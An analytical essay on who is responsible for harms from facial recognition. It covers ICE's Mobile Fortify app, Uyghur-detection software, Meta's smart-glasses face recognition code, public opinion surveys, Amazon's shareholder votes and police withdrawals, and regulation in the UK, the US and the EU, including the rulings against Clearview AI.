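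Correct identification can still harm people who watch and film immigration raids. For NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026), reporters collected dozens of accounts of confrontations with agents. Activists and journalists described agents photographing their faces or number plates, calling them by name or leading them to their own homes. A Minneapolis woman called Emily said someone in an ICE vehicle had photographed her and her car. She took this to mean "We see you. We can get to you whenever we want to." Agents could have found her name from her number plate without facial recognition, so we cannot attribute every such case to the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify. When someone is on foot, however, agents may have only a face to identify them by.

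If The Biggish is right about the software, NEC's algorithm produced the wrong names, although ICE decided to treat a match as conclusive. The government is mostly responsible for the app's reach. It supplied the photographs, linked the databases, set the 15-year limit and sent agents into the street, and according to Wired, DHS approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews. NEC's part in that reach fits Werner Vogels's comparison with steel better than anything PimEyes does, but the comparison would be weaker if NEC knew how agents would use the software before supplying it.

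More agencies may soon have the same power. CBP launched a related app in 2025 for local police who carry out immigration duties. It shows an officer an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go. Another privacy document, reported in June 2026, suggests that more than 1,000 state and local agencies could get an app that is probably a version of Mobile Fortify.

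#### The lawsuits

The woman in Oregon, whom court papers call M-J-M-A, is a plaintiff in a class action. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that ICE agents also testified about a second app, Elite, which shows them on a map where to look for people. In February 2026 the court temporarily barred ICE from making civil immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless agents first establish probable cause in each case, which includes assessing whether the person is likely to flee. Yoder's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (2026) reports that the government appealed on 6 April. Inside Class Actions' *Class certification granted in ICE warrantless arrest lawsuit* (2026) reported in July that the judge had certified the class, so a single ruling can protect everyone in it.

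The suit challenges the arrests, so even if the plaintiffs won on every claim, agents who made the required assessment could keep using the app to scan faces.

People who observed ICE operations have brought a separate case in Maine. Court records show that ICE's files on a person can feed into CBP's border screening (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). An observer could therefore face extra questions when returning from a holiday. No evidence yet confirms that Mobile Fortify supplied any of the information in this case.

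### Software built to flag Uyghurs

In each case so far, the maker could point to another use for the same software. It is much harder to name another use for an alarm that goes off when a camera detects a Uyghur, a member of the mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese authorities have detained in large numbers. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that the authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used software 500,000 times in one month to check whether a face belonged to a Uyghur.

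Software that detects Uyghurs classifies people, as gender classifiers do, rather than identifying individuals. A developer can only build it deliberately, by collecting photographs of Uyghurs, labelling them, training the software to distinguish Uyghurs from other people and adding the result to the product as a feature. A more accurate version would flag fewer members of other minorities by mistake, but it would also be more useful for persecuting Uyghurs.

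Several companies disowned the feature after IPVM, an American firm that researches the surveillance industry, found evidence of it:

- **Hikvision** had marketed a camera that could recognise Uyghurs. It removed the web page in 2019 after IPVM asked about it.
- **Huawei and Megvii** had tested Megvii's software on Huawei's equipment in 2018, and their report listed a Uyghur alarm among the functions that passed. When IPVM and the Washington Post revealed this in December 2020, Huawei replied that it was only a test, without any real-world use, and that it supplied general-purpose products. Megvii said its systems were not designed to target or label ethnic groups.
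- **Alibaba** said the same month that it was dismayed to learn that its cloud division had developed ethnicity tagging in a test, and that it had removed the tag.

The test report does not prove that police ever used the system, but Megvii's denial is hard to reconcile with its software having passed a test of a named function. "General-purpose" describes Huawei's servers much better than it describes the alarm. Alibaba gave the best of these answers because it accepted that building the feature was wrong, regardless of who might have used it.

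Removing ethnicity detection from facial recognition software does not make the rest of the software safe. Chinese identity records include ethnicity, so police could fill an ordinary watchlist with Uyghurs' identity photographs. A recognition algorithm that cannot detect ethnicity would then raise much the same alarm. The police would have chosen the target, and the developer would have supplied something closer to the neutral tool described in the dual-use defence, but the developer would still have to decide whether to sell to those police.

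### Meta's NameTag

Smart glasses could give ordinary people something like Mobile Fortify without the government databases. In June 2026 Wired reported that Meta had added code for a face recognition system called NameTag to the phone app for its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) explains that the app could turn a face from the camera into a template and compare it with others stored on the phone. People had installed the app on more than 50 million phones. NameTag was switched off, but Meta had been adding its components in routine updates since January.

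Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Wired that the feature was "purely exploratory" and that the company had made no final decision. Meta removed the code on 5 June, the day after the report. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, notes that Meta had said the software "does not exist". That may have been true of a usable feature, but the code was on customers' phones. Dormant code harms nobody by itself, but with this code Meta could have turned a camera many people already wore into a face scanner without selling them anything new.

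Meta did not give up the idea. In July its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company was exploring several uses of facial recognition in the glasses, including helping people with impaired vision (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Such help is a serious benefit, since a blind person may not know that a friend has entered the room until the friend speaks. Even Luke Stark, who compared facial recognition to plutonium, would consider an exception for a device that did this. But this is a reason to build a tool for blind people rather than to add facial recognition to Ray-Bans, since most people who buy them can see.

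As a compromise, smart glasses could recognise only people the wearer knows. In a reader poll in Horne (2026), *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, 14 percent accepted the feature on that condition, another 14 percent liked it without the condition and 68 percent rejected it. The poll is weak evidence of public opinion because it had only 69 votes, all from people who chose to answer. The compromise would keep most of the feature's benefit. Sighted people can recognise their friends by sight but do not learn strangers' names that way, so a blind person would lose little if the glasses did not name strangers.

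Limiting the glasses to recognising people the wearer knows might also prevent the harm, depending on who counts as known. If the wearer can add anyone, a stalker can add a woman from her dating profile and use the glasses to pick her out of a crowd. If Meta counted everyone with a public Instagram account, the glasses would identify millions of strangers. The safest version would require each person to agree, on their own phone, before a particular wearer's glasses could recognise them, and would let them withdraw consent later. This would be tedious to set up, but most people have only a few dozen friends and colleagues they would want to add.

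The glasses would still have to scan every face in view to find the familiar ones. If the phone deletes a stranger's template at once and sends nothing to Meta, the intrusion seems small to us. If the phone keeps the template, the wearer is collecting biometric data on everyone he passes. Bystanders could not tell which was happening. A warning light would not be enough, since Horne reports that some owners have disabled the light that shows when the glasses are recording.

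The limit would also last only as long as Meta chose to keep it. Meta could extend recognition from friends to strangers with another routine update, whereas a broom cannot gain a new function after it is sold. Meta could make that change harder by keeping the feature off ordinary glasses, offering it only to people who need it, and having outside experts check each change to the matching rules. A company whose main aim was to help blind people would lose little by accepting those conditions.

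## How the public, investors, companies and lawmakers responded

Most people in Britain accept police use of facial recognition, and more Americans think it a good idea than a bad one. The surveys show much less public trust in those who use the technology. Amazon's shareholders refused to stop sales to governments, but the company stopped most sales to the police a year later. Lawmakers have mostly written rules for users, though European regulators have fined one developer for how it built its product.

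### What people in Britain accept

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Researchers drew the sample at random from a panel in January 2025 and asked how far people "support or oppose the use of facial recognition technology in policing". Sixty-four percent supported it and 11 percent opposed it.

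They also described four uses and asked how acceptable each one was.

| Use | Always or usually acceptable | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching police images for a suspect after a crime | 81% | 16% | 1% |
| Live cameras looking for vulnerable people | 65% | 26% | 5% |
| Live cameras looking for suspects | 59% | 29% | 8% |
| An officer photographing someone in the street | 50% | 34% | 11% |

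The Home Office adds the first two columns and reports, for example, that 88 percent find live searches for suspects acceptable. That is a generous reading, because someone who answers "sometimes" may want a court to approve each deployment. None of the four descriptions mentioned wrong matches, so the answers mainly measure approval of the software when it works as intended.

Acceptance depended on place as much as purpose. Of those surveyed, 81 percent accepted live cameras at airports, 64 percent at protests and 37 percent on residential streets. Even among the 306 people who had said that police should never use live cameras to find suspects, 54 percent made an exception for murder. Most people evidently judge the uses one by one, which is what supporters of regulation want the law to do. But a person can approve of a search for a murderer and still think it doesn't justify the permanent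 cameras it requires, and the researchers did not ask about that trade-off.

White people were more likely than others to support police use of facial recognition, and Black people were more likely to oppose it. The sample included only 207 Black respondents, so percentages for them could be wrong by seven points or more. Support was 81 percent among people who trusted the police completely and 30 percent among those who did not trust them at all.

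The most common worry, chosen from a list by 68 percent, was that someone might misuse or hack the technology. False identification came second, at 49 percent, and only 20 percent chose bias. However, the survey took place more than ten months before the Home Office published the evidence of racial bias in the Police National Database's software. The wording of the question also matters, because people may believe that bias is possible without choosing it as one of their own concerns. In a February 2025 survey of 3,216 UK adults for the ICO, 49 percent believed that facial recognition might work less well for some demographic groups.

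A separate survey from 2024–25 found a wider racial gap. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence* reports that 57 percent of Black people and 52 percent of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39 percent of the public. Yet 91 percent of the public thought it beneficial, according to the Home Office's summary of research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Many people must therefore both see a benefit and worry about it, so neither figure alone is a good guide to what they would allow.

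In January 2026, University of Reading researchers surveyed 1,001 people in England and Wales about police facial recognition and, separately, about whether they trusted the police to use it responsibly, according to Policing Insight. Almost 80 percent were comfortable with police using it to search for people on watchlists, about the same as in a 2020 survey of 1,107 people across the UK. But the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly had fallen from 63 to about 55 percent. The two surveys covered slightly different areas, though that is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Respondents distinguished the technology from its users, as the dual-use defence does, and many were comfortable with the technology but didn't trust the police with it.

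### What Americans accept

Americans are more divided. The Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* found that 46 percent thought widespread police use would be a good idea for society, 27 percent thought it would be a bad idea, and 27 percent were unsure. According to ID Tech, Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021. Most of the wrongful arrests described earlier were not yet public.

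Large majorities of respondents expected both benefits and harms. Seventy-eight percent thought police would probably or definitely find more missing people, and 69 percent thought police would be able to track everyone's location at all times. About six in ten accepted scanning people at concerts or protests, but 68 percent rejected scanning people as they walk down the street, as live facial recognition does in London.

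Pew also asked whether police should be able to arrest someone solely because a program identified them as involved in a crime, even if there was a small chance that the program was wrong. Seventy percent said no and 27 percent said yes. The detectives who obtained warrants on little more than a match therefore acted against the view of most Americans and against their own departments' policies. Sixty-four percent said they would find police use of the software more acceptable if officers were trained about its errors.

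Twenty-eight percent of Black adults thought that widespread use of facial recognition would definitely lead to more false arrests, compared with 19 percent of Hispanic and 11 percent of white adults. Nearly half of Black adults thought police would definitely monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others, compared with 18 percent of white adults.

A more recent poll suggests that support has grown. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 48 percent of 2,202 registered voters supported the use of facial recognition software in general, up from 42 percent in June 2019. The gap between the parties doubled in that time, and Republicans are now 12 points more likely than Democrats to support it. Majorities approved of its use by police, airport security and banks, but only 37 percent approved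 of social media companies using it. Facial recognition "in general" also includes uses such as unlocking a phone, so the poll doesn't show how much of the increase concerns surveillance.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | January 2025 | 3,920, England and Wales | Support or oppose police use? | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| ICO | February 2025 | 3,216, UK | Comfortable with police use? | 63% comfortable |
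| University of Reading | January 2026 | 1,001, England and Wales | Trust police to use it responsibly? | About 55% trust them |
| Pew | November 2021 | 10,260, US | Widespread police use good or bad for society? | 46% good, 27% bad |
| Morning Consult | August 2025 | 2,202 registered voters, US | Support its use in general? | 48% support |

### Whether anyone asked who is to blame

The Home Office, Pew and Morning Consult have not reported any question about who is responsible when somebody misuses the software, though the Home Office has not yet published all of its questions. This is a serious gap, because since 2018 companies have been telling the public who is responsible.

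Pew asked who should play a major role in setting standards for police use of facial recognition. Respondents could choose more than one group: 51 percent chose police departments, 49 percent federal agencies, 41 percent the companies that develop the technology and 40 percent ordinary people. The answers are an imperfect measure of whom people blame, since someone might want developers to help write the rules because they understand the product, or want to exclude them because they profit from it. An earlier Pew survey in 2019 found that 56 percent of Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, while only 36 percent trusted technology companies to do so, according to The Hill's *People of color less likely to trust law enforcement's use* and Security Magazine's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*.

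Accuracy was the top priority for regulation among the ICO's respondents, at 53 percent, followed by police training at 35 percent and freedom from bias at 33 percent. The police are responsible for training, while accuracy and bias depend heavily on the developer.

*Citizen Consultation* (2025), by CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, surveyed 10,114 people in the UK online about police use of AI in general and found 61.3 percent in favour. According to Biometric Update's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*, many respondents feared that the police would shift "blame" onto the technology when something went wrong. Companies that use the dual-use defence make the opposite argument, that the user is responsible.

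In 2020, the journal Nature surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI, and reported that most of them had ethical concerns. They disagreed on some questions, such as whether scientists need people's consent before using photographs of their faces. The survey is now six years old, and researchers with strong views may have been more likely to answer it.

### Amazon's employees and shareholders

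In June 2018, within weeks of the ACLU's first letter, Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police and providing cloud services to Palantir, a data company whose software ICE used. An employee writing anonymously that October said that more than 450 colleagues had signed. Also in June 2018, more than 100 Microsoft employees signed a letter asking their company to cancel its contract with ICE.

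Neither letter changed the company's policy at the time, and only a small share of Amazon's workforce signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon shareholders vote down facial recognition, climate change proposals* (2019) reported that a later employee letter about climate change drew more than 7,600 signatures. But employees risked more by opposing a product Amazon was selling than by asking it to plan for climate change, so the comparison may understate how many agreed with the earlier letter.

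Amazon shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition in May 2019. The company had tried to keep them off the agenda, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission made it allow a vote. According to WTVR's *Amazon wins facial recognition vote* (2019), one proposal asked the board to stop selling Rekognition to governments unless an outside evaluation found that the software did not contribute to "actual or potential violations of civil and human rights". The other asked only for an independent study of the risks.

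The proposal to halt sales won 2.4 percent of the votes and the proposal for a study won 27.5 percent (Dastin, 2019, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*). Bezos controlled about 16 percent of the shares, and the board opposed every proposal from outside shareholders (GeekWire, 2019). Open MIC, which organised the call for a study, calculated that 37 percent of the other shareholders supported it (*In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*). Leaving out Bezos's shares in the same way would raise support for halting sales to only about 3 percent, so his stake does not explain that defeat.

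The wording may explain some of the difference. No evaluator could honestly certify that a product used by police forces has no potential to violate anyone's rights, so the condition amounted to a permanent ban. A study was a much smaller demand. An investor could vote for one because facial recognition might harm people or because a scandal might harm the share price, and we can't tell from the vote which reason applied.

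Support for a study grew in later years. *Rekognition*, an entry in the database of the UN-backed investor network PRI, records 37.48 percent for one later version of the proposal, and PRI records 40.69 percent for another. By then the proposers had new arguments. In one version, also kept by PRI, they pointed out that several cities and states had banned government use of the technology, and that Amazon had advertised Rekognition's ability to detect fear in a face. A large minority of the votes came from shareholders who were no longer satisfied by the company's statement that it had received no reports of misuse.

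### The withdrawals of 2020 and 2021

George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 led to protests across the United States. That June, three companies changed their policies on facial recognition within four days of one another. They made different promises and have kept them to different degrees.

**IBM** told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. It said it opposed the use of any such technology, including other companies', for mass surveillance or racial profiling. In 2023, however, IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a biometrics platform that was to include face matching. Its withdrawal had covered only general-purpose products, and IBM said the contract was not for mass surveillance and was consistent with its promise.

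**Amazon** announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition on 10 June and extended it in 2021 until further notice. The pause covers face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, but not searches for missing people. From the start, Amazon also exempted organisations that use the software against human trafficking and child exploitation. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon denied that this broke its commitment.

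On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition software to US police departments until Congress passed a national law grounded in human rights. The company gave up little by promising this, since Brad Smith said it was not selling the software to US police anyway. Congress has not passed such a law, so the bar remains. In 2024 Microsoft also banned US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

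In November 2021 Facebook switched off the system that suggested names for people in photographs, and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited growing public concern and unclear regulation. Earlier that year a court had approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users in Illinois, who said it had collected their face templates without consent. The company, now called Meta, never gave up the technology altogether. In 2024 it began testing facial recognition to detect advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. By 2026 it was exploring facial recognition for smart glasses, which a coalition that included EPIC, a US privacy group, called "dangerous and reckless".

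One investor thought these companies had conceded the critics' point. Explaining a vote for a study of Rekognition, it called the decision to halt "a de facto admission that the technology can cause serious harm", according to PRI. That seems to us too strong for Amazon, which did not say that Rekognition had harmed anyone and presented the pause as time for Congress to act. A company may withdraw a product from one market because the publicity has become damaging, while still believing that the critics are wrong.

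Amazon did make a narrower and perhaps more important concession, that it could choose which uses of Rekognition to allow. Werner Vogels had said in 2019 that it was not Amazon's decision whether customers used the software ethically. A year later Amazon cut off detectives but kept serving people who search for missing children, a use it considered beneficial. This is consistent with the claim that the tool has good and bad uses, but not with the claim that a maker has no control over how it is used once it is sold.

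The withdrawals also provided fairly good evidence for the argument that someone else would sell the software anyway. Clearview, Idemia and NEC kept supplying the police, and British and American forces now run hundreds of thousands of searches a year. Three of the world's largest technology companies could not end police use by leaving the market or never properly entering it. Smith had given this as his reason for wanting a law.

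### Rules for the people who use it

The table sorts the main laws and rulings by whom they bind. A government that fully accepted the dual-use defence would have only rules of the first kind, and they would punish only bad uses.

| Rule | Binds the user? | Binds the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban (2019) | City departments | No |
| Portland, Oregon's bans (2020) | City departments, and businesses open to the public | No |
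| Detroit settlement (2024) | City police | No |
| Planned UK law | Police, other public bodies and businesses | Indirectly, through compulsory testing |
| Washington State law (2020) | State and local agencies | Yes, through testing and repair |
| Illinois biometric privacy law (2008) | Private companies that collect faceprints | Yes, if it collects them |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Police and other users | Yes |
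| European rulings against Clearview | Seldom | Yes, for collecting photographs |

San Francisco was the first US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, and Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and others followed. Portland, Oregon, went further by forbidding private businesses to use it in places open to the public. Lawmakers in these cities rejected the conclusion that they should leave the technology alone, but they restricted only its users. A company can still develop the software in San Francisco and sell it to the police in the next county.

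San Francisco had to amend its ban within months because the wording seemed to forbid city employees to carry phones that unlock with a face. The supervisors had objected to using the technology to identify people, but the ban also covered using it to verify that someone is who they claim to be. Other places relaxed their restrictions on police use. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, as murders rose. Virginia went from a near-ban on local police use to a permissive law in one year.

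Virginia's new law slightly constrains developers that want to sell to police in the state. Police may use only an algorithm that has achieved at least 98 percent true positives in a NIST evaluation, with minimal variation between demographic groups. This threshold limits how often the algorithm misses a correct match, but it doesn't limit false positives, which can lead to wrongful arrests.

Bans on use are also hard to enforce from outside. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities did not allow. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the city's rules allowed searches only for specific suspects in violent crimes. These rules did not apply to the technology's makers.

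Detroit kept the technology but restricted how police could use it. A 2019 policy limited searches to serious crimes, forbade live use, and required two examiners and a supervisor to agree on any match. Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 while that policy was in force. The 2024 settlement with Robert Williams added the rule, described earlier, against relying on a match and a lineup. It also required training on the software's higher error rates for people of colour and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to get a warrant. These rules, which came only after several wrongful arrests and a lawsuit, address what went wrong far more directly than the 2019 policy did.

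This pattern is common when one organisation builds a system and another uses it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined who responded to incidents in the AI Incident Database. Among incidents where the developer and deployer were known and different, 37 percent involved a government deployer, and a third of those involved the police. Detroit's changes were among the few responses the study found. Most responses in this group relied on existing institutions, such as courts, rather than on action by the developer.

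### The UK's planned law

The UK has regulated police facial recognition through a mixture of data protection, human rights and equality law. The government proposed a specific framework in December 2025 and published its decisions on 4 November 2026. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026):

- police use must be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area;
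- a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules;
- anyone supplying law enforcement would face independent tests of the technology for bias by age, sex and race;
- businesses, including shops, would have a separate legal code.

Most of this binds the users of facial recognition systems rather than their developers. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) refers to powers and obligations for "those authorised to use these technologies". Compulsory testing would still affect developers, because one whose algorithm failed would lose its police customers. An earlier Home Office paper, *Options assessment*, also mentioned national procurement frameworks, which could have the same effect. But a buyer's standard only stops that buyer from acquiring a bad product. It would not compensate anyone the product had harmed,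 or stop the developer from selling it elsewhere.

The tests would also need a pass mark and would have to use the same thresholds as the police, since the bias can depend on the threshold. The Home Office says it has independently tested a replacement system for retrospective searches and found it free of bias, and that forces can start introducing it in 2027. The department had previously expected the introduction to begin in 2026.

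Critics disagree about what the law should look like. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, told the government in February 2026 that it wanted a model inspired by the EU AI Act. Statewatch warned against copying that act in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, calling the act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch said a government that took its own consultation seriously would have halted police use of facial recognition until the consultation ended, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The government instead paid for more camera vans. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that in June digital rights groups jointly set out the minimum protections they wanted.

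Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, objected that the consultation concentrated on law enforcement, and argued that the same standards should apply to private cameras in public places. The government has since promised a code for businesses. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how anyone would enforce that code, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November.

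techUK, which represents technology companies, supports "clear, consistent regulation". Like Microsoft in 2018, its members can welcome a law of this kind without much inconvenience, since it makes the market more predictable and puts most of the duties on their customers.

### Rules that reach the maker

In 2020, Washington State passed the kind of law Brad Smith had asked for, sponsored by a state senator who worked for Microsoft. A public agency may use a facial recognition service only if the supplier lets outsiders test it for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. If a test finds such differences and the supplier can't refute them, the supplier must produce a plan to fix them within 90 days. Under this law, Amazon could not have answered its auditors' unwelcome test by publishing a summary of its own.

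The EU AI Act goes further. It distinguishes makers ("providers") from users ("deployers"), and some of its prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, cover both. It bans the sale and use of systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. It also bans the sale and use of systems that sort individuals by their faces to infer their race, religion or politics, with an exception for some law enforcement work on lawfully acquired data. Using the Uyghur alarms to infer ethnicity in this way would break that rule in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

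The EU act's best-known prohibition applies only to users of the technology. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to find victims of certain crimes and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry at least four years in prison. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The act does not ban the sale of these systems, because police can use them legally under the exceptions. For live policing, the EU has therefore accepted the view that lawmakers should regulate uses, although it regulates them strictly.

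The act requires makers of permitted identification systems to examine their training data for bias, document how the systems perform, design them so that people can oversee them, and assess the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The last duty directly contradicts the dual-use defence. Under the act, a developer that knows officers tend to treat a lead as proof must do more than tell them not to.

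The act also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national law may exempt the police. Separate checks reduce the risk that one reviewer defers to the other, but both can still mistake a lookalike for the right person. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Europe has been quicker to ban a few products than to impose more duties on the companies that make the rest.

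Other authorities have acted against makers without relying on a special law. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which had earlier brought the case against Rite Aid, accused the developer IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its software had no racial or gender bias. The company had said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the commission it used the faces of only about 100,000 people. Customers cannot be responsible for these claims, which the maker put in its own advertising. IntelliVision agreed not to make such claims again without proper testing.

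### The rulings against Clearview AI

Clearview's case is the clearest example of regulators ignoring the dual-use defence. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They objected mainly that Clearview had collected people's photographs and turned them into biometric templates without a legal basis. It had done so before any police officer ran a search, so it made no difference whether the search had a good or bad purpose. Canadian privacy commissioners reached a similar conclusion in 2021 and called the practice mass surveillance.

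Clearview told the Dutch regulator that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. European authorities have so far struggled to collect from the company because it has no assets in their countries. The British regulator, the ICO, fined it about £7.5 million in 2022 but lost on appeal the next year, when a tribunal held that the law did not cover services to foreign police. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction.

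A face search engine can hold Europeans' face data without having an office in Europe. PimEyes was still selling subscriptions to Germans in 2026, more than a year after the EU's ban on untargeted scraping took effect. Regulators have been slow to decide whether the ban covers this kind of search engine.

Illinois had more success because Clearview is an American company. The state's 2008 law requires private companies to get consent before they collect a faceprint and allows individuals to sue, but it does not ban facial recognition. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States and, for five years, to anyone in Illinois, including the police. Police forces in the other 49 states could go on using it.

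Clearview could not afford to pay damages in a separate class action. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in its database a 23 percent stake in the company instead, worth an estimated $51.75 million. They will receive more if Clearview grows, which would mainly come from selling more searches of the database that contains their faces.
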